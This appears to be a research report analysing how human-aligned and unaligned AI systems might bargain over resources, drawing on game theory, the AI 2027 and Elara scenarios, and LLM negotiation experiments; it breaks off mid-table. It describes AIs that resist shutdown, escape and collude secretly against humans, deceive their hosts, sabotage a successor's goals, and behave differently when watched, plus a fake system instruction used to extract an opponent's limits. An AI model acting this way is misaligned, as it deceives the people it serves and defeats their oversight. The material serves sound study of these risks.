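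Suppose the stronger AI offers the human-aligned one 58% under the merger, but might secretly build a successor that gives it nothing. The human-aligned AI expects 48% from a fight, so it should accept only if it is at least 83% sure that the successor is honest, since 0.48/0.58 is about 0.83. If its chances in a fight have already fallen to 10%, it should accept a promised 18% if it is at least 44% sure. A weak AI therefore has reason to accept mergers it can hardly check.

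The AI that knows more about alignment has the advantage here, because it could put a small bias into the successor's goals that the other AI can't detect, perhaps one that shows only after the successor has taken over. The human-aligned AI might be the one that knows more, since someone managed to align it. But a developer's success in aligning an AI doesn't mean that the AI can detect sabotage by a more capable rival.

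The AIs could build the successor in a place that both can inspect and transfer their resources gradually, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. Gatlen also considers a lottery in which one AI survives and the other is deleted. If an open fight gave one AI a 40% chance of winning and the other 10%, with a 50% chance that both were destroyed, a lottery could raise their chances to 80% and 20%. But the lottery doesn't solve the enforcement problem, because something would have to delete the loser and each AI might attack before the draw.

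### Deals that need uncertainty

The AIs in the Fearon model agree that the human-aligned side will decline. Before anyone knows who will lead, AIs may have another reason to make a deal, which is to insure themselves against ending up behind. Nobody would offer that insurance once the outcome was known. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of agreement that depend on this uncertainty.

In the first kind of agreement, the parties don't know who will get the larger share. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources, with the loser getting 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally. There are four such increases between 1 and 10,000, so an even chance of winning is worth two of them, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal could give each country 5,000. With odds of 90 to 10, an even split is still better for both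 than a race. With odds of 99 to 1, the leader would insist on at least 91% of the resources.

In the second kind, the parties don't know how much there will be to divide. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space opens up for private ownership and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie values resources linearly and Bob is risk-averse. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the good case, and she agrees to give him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and his prospects go from being worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units to being worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5. A human-aligned AI could make a similar deal with a paperclip maximiser, giving up some distant galaxies if they can be reached in exchange for a secure minimum if they can't.

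In the third kind, the two sides don't know which moral or theoretical claims are true. Suppose Ava and Ben have 50 units of resources each. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources can do 100 times as much good as they ordinarily would, while Ben values resources equally in both cases. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the high-stakes case turns out to be true, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. His expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. A paperclip maximiser would be ideal for Ben's role, because moral discoveries don't change how much it values paperclips. The two sides would still need a judge they both trusted to decide which case had come true.

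### Ahead, behind, or about to fall behind

The gains from sharing risk depend heavily on what the unaligned AI wants. Suppose, using Forethought's numbers, that the human-aligned AI has only a 10% chance of ending up in control. If both AIs value each tenfold increase in resources equally and split the surplus evenly, the human-aligned AI gets about 30% of the resources. A paperclip maximiser that values resources linearly would demand at least 90%, leaving the human-aligned AI at most 10%, or about 5% if they split the surplus evenly.

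Against a linear rival, a deal can at best turn a chance *p* of getting everything into a guaranteed share *p*, unless a race would also waste resources. Such a deal could protect people from a 90% chance of losing almost everything, though it doesn't raise the human-aligned AI's expected share.

A human-aligned AI that is behind should usually want a deal early. Suppose both sides are risk-averse and expect news that will move the AI's chance from 10% to either 5% or 15%. If they split the surplus evenly now, the AI gets about 3,010 of the 10,000 units. If it waits, it gets about 1,850 or 3,750, for an average of 2,800. Waiting therefore lowers the AI's average by about 210 units and raises the leader's by the same amount, which gives the leader a reason to hold out. Forethought points out that the side behind can offer slightly better terms to settle now. The AI could accept about 2,800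 for certain, leaving the leader with 7,200. Because both are risk-averse, they would prefer this to waiting for the news.

A human-aligned AI that is ahead can bargain harder, but it may still want insurance against losing. If it had a 90% chance of winning, it could guarantee itself nearly 90% of the resources by giving slightly more than 10% to a rival that values resources linearly. That deal should be very attractive to people who care most about avoiding disaster, but people who value resources linearly would gain nothing from it unless it also prevented a wasteful race or a war.

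A human-aligned AI with 60% of the resources but slower growth than its rival might have a 60% chance of winning a fight now, which makes it strong in Fearon's model, but only a 10% chance of coming out on top later, which puts it already behind in Forethought's. It should seek a deal immediately, while a fight would still badly hurt its rival. The rival has reason to delay unless the human-aligned AI would actually fight or can offer enough that waiting isn't worth the risk.

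### Settling before people know what they want

An early deal can also be a bad one, because people may agree to it before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Someone who now wants only a comfortable life on Earth might likewise give up a galaxy and later think of many uses for it.

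The human-aligned side has to choose between bargaining while it is strong and waiting until people understand their own values. A paperclip maximiser doesn't face this choice because its goal is already clear.

An early agreement can reduce the loss by settling who owns what, but not how the owners will use it. Dividing up galaxies leaves people free to keep thinking about what to do with them, while creating a joint successor with a detailed description of human welfare may make today's mistakes permanent. Forethought also suggests capping how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps at 10%. A cap that low would limit the harm from a foolish trade, but it would leave 90% of the human-aligned AI's resources outside the deal, where a stronger rival could take them.

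Forethought's other safeguards include a clause that cancels the deal if a wiser AI later judges that someone misunderstood the terms. This could work well between two people, but a rising AI that had made a deal with a declining one would have a strong incentive to claim a misunderstanding. By then, it might also be strong enough to choose the judge.

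## Written scenarios: three imagined settlements among AIs

To estimate how much a human-aligned AI would get using bargaining theory, we must first specify the odds of winning a fight, the damage a fight would do, and which AIs take part in the talks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, has written three scenarios that fill in these details. Two are the "race" and "slowdown" endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The third, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, followed in early 2026, and this report calls it the Elara scenario, after the human-aligned AI in it.

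All three stories begin with a race between American AI companies, led by the fictional OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent. OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research and turns out to be unaligned.

### The race ending: nobody bargains for people

OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, is also unaligned, and its goals differ somewhat from Agent-4's. The American side, OpenBrain, is stronger. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain about twice DeepCent's compute in early 2027, and DeepCent is three months behind by that November.

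In 2028 the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans, and each persuades its own country to build up its military. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, but the public believes it wants America, China and everyone else to flourish.

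People live well for a while, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Then the robot economy runs out of room. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible revival.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give the weights in Consensus-1's merged objective. They also leave out how the Chinese AI's goals shape the final result, because it didn't seem important to them. Neither omission changes the outcome for people, since any mixture of two goals that give people no weight also gives them none.

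Even a tiny weight on human survival might have changed this ending. Agent-5 is so patient that it would lose almost nothing by settling space a few years later. If Consensus-1 is equally patient, it could have left people alone and expanded into space with little loss. By the earlier estimate, an AI that wanted only to save Earth would have needed a bargaining weight of about a billionth. The unaligned AIs might even have supplied that weight themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent, though the race ending assumes that it doesn't care enough.

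### The slowdown ending: a strong advocate gets most of space

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new model whose reasoning people can read. This slows OpenBrain's research at first. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, but its replacement speeds it up only by a factor of 20, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up.

The US government makes up for the loss by having five other American AI companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%.

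In this scenario, alignment causes a one-off delay, and much of the recovery comes from the other American companies' resources. Without a government behind it, a human-aligned AI would have had to catch up through its own growth.

OpenBrain's next model, Safer-4, is superintelligent and aligned to the committee of executives and officials who control it. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 contacts it in secret and admits to being unaligned. DeepCent-2 wants to spend the rest of time on interesting research, gathering resources from the stars as it goes, and it cares nothing for China. The two AIs quickly agree on these terms in *AI 2027*:

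- Safer-4 gets property rights to "most of the resources in space", because it and its American partners are more powerful. DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
- Safer-4 can do basically whatever it wants with Earth.
- If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for an extra few percent of resources.

Like Bill and Jack in Nash's example, the AIs gain by trading things they value differently. DeepCent-2 gives up a planet and a government it doesn't care about, and Safer-4 gives up some distant matter.

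The AIs again build a successor called Consensus-1, but this one enforces their division of property instead of merging their goals. That duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it. The AIs design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by quitting halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because once Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of the chips in both countries, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other country.

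DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders that the deal is an ordinary peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports everything to the White House. Around 2030 the AIs on both sides help protesters overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed. Other countries join a world government under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

### The Elara scenario: a strong advocate gets a quarter

The two main changes in the Elara scenario are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. One competitor, Elaris Labs, builds the human-aligned Elara-3, and the US government has OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris. Agent-4 survives abroad, where more than a dozen countries run it, and works closely with DeepCent's AI, here called Deep-2.

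By December 2027 Elara-3 has narrowly regained the lead for the United States, which has far more compute than its rivals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and expect their position to worsen. But they have conventional and biological weapons, and influence over several armies. After failing to provoke a large enough war between countries, they offer to let Elara-3 have Earth if it shares the rest of the universe with them.

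Deep-2 gets rights to 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. These are shares of the settlement, not bargaining weights, because each AI controls its own part of space.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the two unaligned AIs ask for more than their strength justifies, and gives two reasons why they succeed. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction that a war would bring. It is also risk-averse, like the people it represents, and would rather accept a small part of the universe than risk losing everything. The other AIs know this.

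They are themselves much more willing to gamble. They expect the United States to leave them powerless if they merely survive, and they value whole galaxies so highly that even a small chance of winning them is worth a high risk of destruction. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any country that hosts Agent-4.

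All three AIs help design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, but they need almost a year to make enough chips for it. Until then, the countries that sign the public arms-control treaty shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. They also try to keep hidden compute below 5% of the total, and the United States runs a huge surveillance programme to stop Agent-4 from making more biological weapons.

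This shutdown mostly holds back Elara-3, which would otherwise leave its rivals behind. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise to share space later, for the reasons Fearon gave, so Elara-3 has to stop growing while the three AIs build an enforcer together. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. The three AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, they gave Consensus-1 the right goals.

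### Why the stronger side did worse

Elara-3 seems at least as strong as Safer-4, but it gets a quarter of space while Safer-4 gets most of it. We can check whether Nash's rule explains the difference.

Suppose that Safer-4's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two sides' compute. With five times as much compute as the other side, its chance is 83%. Elara-3's chance is 90% if its rivals are right that theirs is 10%. This is generous to Elara-3, because a war could also end with no winner. Suppose too that a fight would destroy a fifth of all resources, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain as one party. The table shows what the human-aligned AI would get under different assumptions about the people it represents. As before, *k* is the extra loss that a fight causes those people.

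| Assumption about people | Safer-4's share of space | Elara-3's share of space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They value resources linearly | 77% | 82% |
| They are risk-averse (square-root values) | 71% | 78% |
| A fight also harms them, with *k* = 0.3 | 62% | 67% |
| A fight also harms them, with *k* = 1.14 | 20% | 25% |
| A quarter of space fully satisfies them | 25% | 25% |
| What happens in the story | "most" | 25% |

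Elara-3 never does worse than Safer-4 under the same assumption, so strength doesn't explain the difference. The destruction of resources doesn't explain it either, because with linear values a more destructive war would pull Elara-3's share towards 50% but never below it.

The scenario's own explanation, risk aversion, works only if the aversion is extreme. Someone with a 90% chance of winning isn't taking a very large gamble, and square-root values reduce Elara-3's share by only four percentage points. Nash's rule would give people exactly Earth and a quarter of space if they wanted that much and had no use for more, but the scenario's last line about humanity is that it has lost three quarters of its potential forever, which suggests that people did have a use for more.

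Aversion to war can explain the 25%, but people would have to dread the war more than losing all of space. Many people would give up every galaxy they will never see to save the people they know. But the calculation applies only if they also care about those galaxies in proportion to their number.

The required dread is smaller if Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain as separate parties. Each of the three AIs then gets a third of the surplus, and *k* needs to be only about 0.8. But Nash's rule can't explain why Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4. A fight is worth only 8% of space to the two of them together, so their shares could differ by at most eight percentage points. Deep-2 gets 25 points more than Agent-4, which looks more like a division in proportion to power.

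The slowdown ending is hard to reconcile with such a strong fear of war. Safer-4 gets more than half of space only if *k* is below about 0.53, or below about 0.11 if its odds of winning depend on research speed (200 to 150) instead of compute. But a war in that scenario might well be nuclear, and if Safer-4 cared about the deaths as much as Elara-3 apparently does, DeepCent-2 could have demanded about 80% of space.

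Perhaps DeepCent-2 is less willing to start a war than Agent-4 and Deep-2 are. A reader of the Elara scenario asked why those two would reveal weapons they had worked so hard to hide. Its author replied that if Elara-3 refused the deal, they would attack immediately, before it could disarm them. They prefer a 10% chance of everything to waiting until Elara-3 is far ahead and getting nothing, so they would attack even if Elara-3 never gave in to threats. DeepCent-2 is also falling behind, but it accepts the smaller share without a fight.

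Agent-4 and Deep-2 would also gain from any deal that gave them more than 8% of space between them. They get 75%, so Elara-3 could have offered much less and still left them better off than a war would. Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might have kept racing and "won everything". He also thinks there might have been a third world war.

The AI Futures Project lists more general advantages for each side. An aligned AI can prove its alignment more easily because it is telling the truth, and it has human support, which gives Elara-3 enough compute to overtake its rivals. An unaligned AI can cause harm wherever attack is easier than defence, and it doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law. In the formula, human support mainly raises the chance of winning, while a rival's readiness to do harm mainly raises *k*. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage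 points adds eight points to the human-aligned AI's share, and raising *k* by 0.16 cancels that gain.

### Earth comes cheap

In both stories with a human-aligned AI, its rivals let it have Earth in exchange for almost nothing. For people who want only Earth, Elara-3's deal is as good as Safer-4's. This depends on the writers' assumption that the unaligned AIs barely care about Earth.

The assumption seems reasonable for AIs that plan to use the stars, but Agent-4's behaviour shows that it offers little protection by itself. In the race ending, machines cover Earth with laboratories, data centres and particle colliders that suit Agent-4's tastes. In the Elara scenario, Agent-4 gives the planet away. Its goals can be the same in both, because in the race ending it can use Earth without giving anyone else a share, while in the Elara scenario another AI wants Earth and has something to trade.

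### Whose interests the AIs represent

In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies". Safer-4 answers to a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The story leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or keeps it permanently. Rodriguez and Cox describe the story's two endings more darkly, as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

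Elara-3's 25% of space is also for the United States and its allies. The closest allies in the scenario are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. With the United States, they have about a tenth of the world's population. China, Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan together have well over three billion people, and all six rely on Deep-2 or Agent-4. Those AIs bargain for themselves and tell their hosts nothing about the division of space.

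Later the Chinese government falls, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Most of humanity may then benefit from Elara-3's share, but only if the Americans and their allies choose to pass it on. If they kept all of it, nine tenths of people would get no more of space than they do in the race ending.

### How the writers arrived at these endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies, governments and AIs, and got comments from more than 100 people.

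This process produced the race ending, which nobody had aimed for. The writers added the slowdown ending later to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They found it harder to write, and they think its technical assumptions about alignment are optimistic. So Safer-4 gets a favourable deal partly because the writers were looking for a good ending.

The Elara scenario was written in a training programme for AI safety researchers, with a lot of help from two of the *AI 2027* writers. Its author thinks its events are the most likely course, while the two writers call them at least plausible. He is more optimistic about alignment than most of the group, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out aligned. He finds it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and he let it hold largely because that was easier to work out.

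The three stories aren't independent evidence that AIs would build something like Consensus-1. The Elara scenario takes the idea from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried an ending with no Consensus-1 and another where it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

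Critics have questioned several steps that the settlements depend on. Gatlen doubts that AIs with different abilities could build a successor that both trust. A reader of the Elara scenario argued that the public and the US government would barely react to the danger, citing polls in which people ranked AI among the least important issues. Elara-3's bargaining advantage depends on the government devoting so much of the country's compute to it. The author agreed that the government might well fail to act.

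Another reader asked what it would mean for an AI to own anything. Companies own the chips today and grow by attracting investors, but those arrangements might not survive more than a few further doublings of compute. Someone answered that owning a thing means being able to direct its use and keep others away from it, which Consensus-1's robot police would make possible. That definition is workable, but under it Elara-3's 25% is only as secure as Consensus-1.

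Kokotajlo says the sudden crisis and grand treaty in the Elara scenario feel a bit too fast and optimistic to him. He takes them seriously anyway, because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. But the players in those exercises are people, who may dislike war more than an unaligned AI would and be readier to compromise.

The stories can show that certain assumptions fit together, for example that an AI with only a 10% chance of victory could still have something to bargain with, but not how likely those assumptions are. Each exact date or percentage makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, and says that even its median guess about the pace of AI progress in 2027 could be about five times too fast or too slow.

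The *AI 2027* writers wouldn't choose either of their endings. In 2026 they published the plan they do recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on limits that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under Plan A, people would do the bargaining themselves, before any AI was strong enough to demand a share.

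## Experiments: whether a more capable AI negotiator wins more for the people it represents

Nash's rule assumes that both sides bargain equally well. If they don't, a human-aligned AI could get a larger or smaller share than the rule gives it. Researchers have had AI models bargain with each other over prices and contracts, and the results give some idea of how much bargaining skill affects the outcome when neither side can use force.

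### How much more the stronger model gets

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, one model sells a product that costs $30 a unit to make, and the other buys it to resell at $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

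In 480 of these negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the surplus as the seller and 52% as the buyer. Averaged over the two roles, it got 59% and GPT-5-mini got 41%. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it held out longer, for about 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 2.0 when GPT-5-mini was selling.

Capability is a poorer guide when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu ran another 1,440 negotiations between the most capable model they had from each company. Here are the results, with the GPT-5-mini pairing for comparison:

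| Pairing | First model's share as buyer | First model's share as seller | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |

A model can be good at finding valuable deals and still get a small share of their value. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max's deals captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.2's. But when Qwen3-Max sold to the other two companies' models, it kept only 27% of the surplus. The reason could be its training data, its safety training, or something else, and the experiment can't separate these.

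How much each side lost by waiting affected the split of the surplus more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did. Liang and Xu told both models how much value each side would lose with every extra round. In the GPT pairings, the buyer got about 26% of the surplus when delay hurt it much more than the seller, and about 67% when delay hurt the seller much more.

Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in how models divide the surplus to patience and only 8% to capability. I put little weight on the 8% figure because it comes from negotiations between copies of the same model, so neither side had an advantage in skill. All the factors together also explained only about 15% of the variation.

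In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), real people had a small stake in the outcome. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got $100 to spend and a Claude agent, which then traded for them on the company's Slack without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods after only one run, an all-Opus one that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

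Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have been better at spotting good ones.

Opus agents also made about two more deals each, a large difference given that the average agent made between five and six per run. For the question of a settlement, this may matter more than the prices, because in the three-way majority game an AI that nobody makes a deal with gets nothing, however well it haggles. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, lets researchers study how agents find trading partners as well as what terms they agree on.

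Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine older models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Each model bargained with every other model, and with itself, over 50 real products from electronics to houses. The buyer had one of five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. When three weaker models bargained against DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1% to 2% more as buyers than a copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, and accepted prices 7% to 14% lower as sellers. These figures come from only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

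A small difference in price can be a large part of the surplus. If a seller won't accept less than $15 and the buyer won't pay more than $25, then $2.68 is 27% of the $10 they have to divide. The 14% in Zhu and colleagues' study is also a fraction of the price. If the goods had cost the seller 80% of the original price, a 14% lower price would have cut its profit by 70%.

Weak models sometimes accepted deals that were worse than no deal. Liang and Xu told their models to refuse any contract that would lose money, but the three least capable ones still let one side take a loss in 19% of negotiations. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group. The most capable models never agreed to a losing deal when bargaining with copies of themselves. When they bargained with each other, it happened three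 times in 1,440 negotiations, always with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

### Whether people notice

After Project Deal, Anthropic asked the employees to rate their deals without telling them which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the run with Opus and 11 preferred the run with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

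With so few people, the survey could have missed a real preference for Opus, and most people wouldn't care much about two or three dollars. But the employees could compare the results of all four runs. People whose AI had negotiated a division of the galaxies would see only one result, so they couldn't easily tell whether a better negotiator would have got them more.

Reaching a deal is also a poor measure of how well an agent served the person it represented. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested models in 1,764 scenarios where an agent negotiates for someone over things like refunds, bills and deposits. Liu checked the records for breaches of five duties taken from the law on human agents, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within one's authority. Overall, the agent breached at least one duty in 48% of agreements, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%.

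People could watch their agent negotiate, but it might behave differently when they aren't there. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiations, and warns that the misaligned behaviour it identifies could do harm outside the laboratory. Supervising a superintelligence in talks with other superintelligences would be harder still, so people would need to be confident it was aligned before the talks began.

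### Warmth and eagerness to agree

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than capability. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

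Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often. When they agreed, they got less than colder agents, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still gained more overall because their talks failed less often.

The study later grew to more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent from the competition called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. It did poorly because other agents kept walking away. Another agent did well by building rapport like a therapist and then using what it learned to get as much as it could.

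The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, since people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on their prices, after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But that was a small market among colleagues, and aggression might matter more between strangers.

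Warmth could be worth more to a human-aligned AI than it was in the competition, because a failure to agree might mean a war. In the earlier example, where the AI has a 60% chance of winning a fight that would also harm people, a deal is worth 0.43 to the AI and a fight 0.18. If warmth raised the chance of a deal from 90% to 100%, the AI could give up 2.5 percentage points of its share and be no worse off.

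Eagerness to agree looks more harmful. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them. Agents based on GPT-4o did about as well as people but tended to make concessions to reach a deal.

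*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Companies train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. A model that has learned to go along with its user might also go along with an opponent.

Quick agreement can also mean a smaller share. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests where the model was selling and spoke first, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. Zhu and colleagues' buyers settled too readily when they had plenty of money. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest.

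Developers can train this habit away. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on small models that often gave up too much when they met resistance. The trained models held firm on what mattered most to the person they represented and conceded on what mattered less. Training a model to imitate examples had the opposite effect, raising the rate of excessive concessions to 29.4% in one test.

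### Honesty and secrets

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself 320 times over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Sometimes only one side knew the other's limit, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The informed side did worse, though in theory it should do better. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the seller and knew the buyer's limit, it got 28% of the surplus, while the uninformed buyer got 69%.

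The informed agents often misled the other side, but this didn't win them a larger share. Another AI rated their honesty at about 1 out of 4, where 0 means outright lies and 2 means keeping quiet without lying. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise found that models could work out what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible. When trained as a buyer, it increased its share of the surplus by 34 to 37 percentage points in the situation it was trained for, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller reduced its honesty score by up to 0.72. One trained seller charged more, on average, than the product was worth to the buyer, who accepted anyway.

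The trained agents' messages stayed bland while their price offers became much tougher, so the results don't show that lying made the money, and an honest agent might be able to learn the same toughness. When a single model was trained to win as both buyer and seller, it reached fewer deals with copies of itself, and in some conditions the total gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

An honest agent can still keep a secret, and sometimes it should. In Liu's benchmark, one sentence that reveals the person's limit reduces the agent's share of the surplus from 0.70 to zero. Liu built that penalty into the fixed formula that the simulated opponents follow. The models in the grocery experiment made poor use of the information they had, but a more capable rival might exploit a revealed limit as fully as Liu's formula does.

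Some agents try to trick the other side into revealing its limit. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, the agent that claimed the most value sent opponents a fake system instruction to list their planned offers, including the best one they would make, and told them that it wouldn't see the answers. Other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. A human-aligned AI might refuse to use this trick, but it would need to be able to resist it when others use it.

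### From small trades to a division of everything

Suppose a human-aligned AI has a 10% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of everything, so it could expect 8% from fighting. If it is a weaker negotiator than its rival by the same margin as GPT-5-mini is weaker than GPT-5.2, it gets that 8% plus 41% of the surplus, or about 16% in total, compared with 18% under Nash's rule. If it were the better negotiator by the same margin, it would get about 20%.

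A difference of two percentage points either way is small, because negotiating skill affects only how the two AIs divide the surplus. Even a perfect negotiator couldn't get its rival to accept less than the rival could get by fighting, unless the rival made a mistake. Some weak models did make such mistakes and accepted losing contracts. The most capable models almost always avoided them, but they only had to check a price and a quantity, which is much easier than checking the goals of a jointly built successor.

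None of these experiments let one party seize what the other had. A more capable AI might design better weapons, grow faster or find allies first, and any of these could change the settlement far more than better negotiation would.

The experiments also provide almost no evidence about Fearon's commitment problem, because no agent had to trust a rival that might later become strong enough to break the deal. The people who swapped snowboards and ping-pong balls were all Anthropic employees, and the other trades took place only in simulations, where the rules of the game settled the outcome.

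Liang and Xu's results on patience may carry over better. People who want food, medicine and safety soon would lose more from a delay than a paperclip maximiser that plans to use the stars for billions of years. In the experiment, an owner could tell an agent to bargain as if it were patient. This pretence would be harder to keep up against an AI that can inspect its rival's goals. A human-aligned AI that really were patient would not need to pretend, but it might keep people waiting too long for help.

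The models in that experiment also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When they bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% where theory predicted about 13%, and 71% where it predicted 91%. A habit like this would help a weak human-aligned AI if its rival shared it. But an unaligned AI might never have learned it, and a developer could train it away quickly. Training Qwen3-8B to bargain harder took no more than a day per run.

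## Observation: who holds compute and capability now, and what restraint costs

Companies and governments own the chips that today's AIs run on and can switch the models off, so an AI with goals of its own would currently enter a negotiation with a resource share of zero. It could gain resources by working through a developer that trusts it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. The developer's computing power would then be a fair guess at what the AI controls. Or it could escape and start with whatever machines it managed to steal or rent. Current figures for computing power give a possible starting position in the first case but very little information about the second.

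### Who holds the chips

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of the five | Share of the world |
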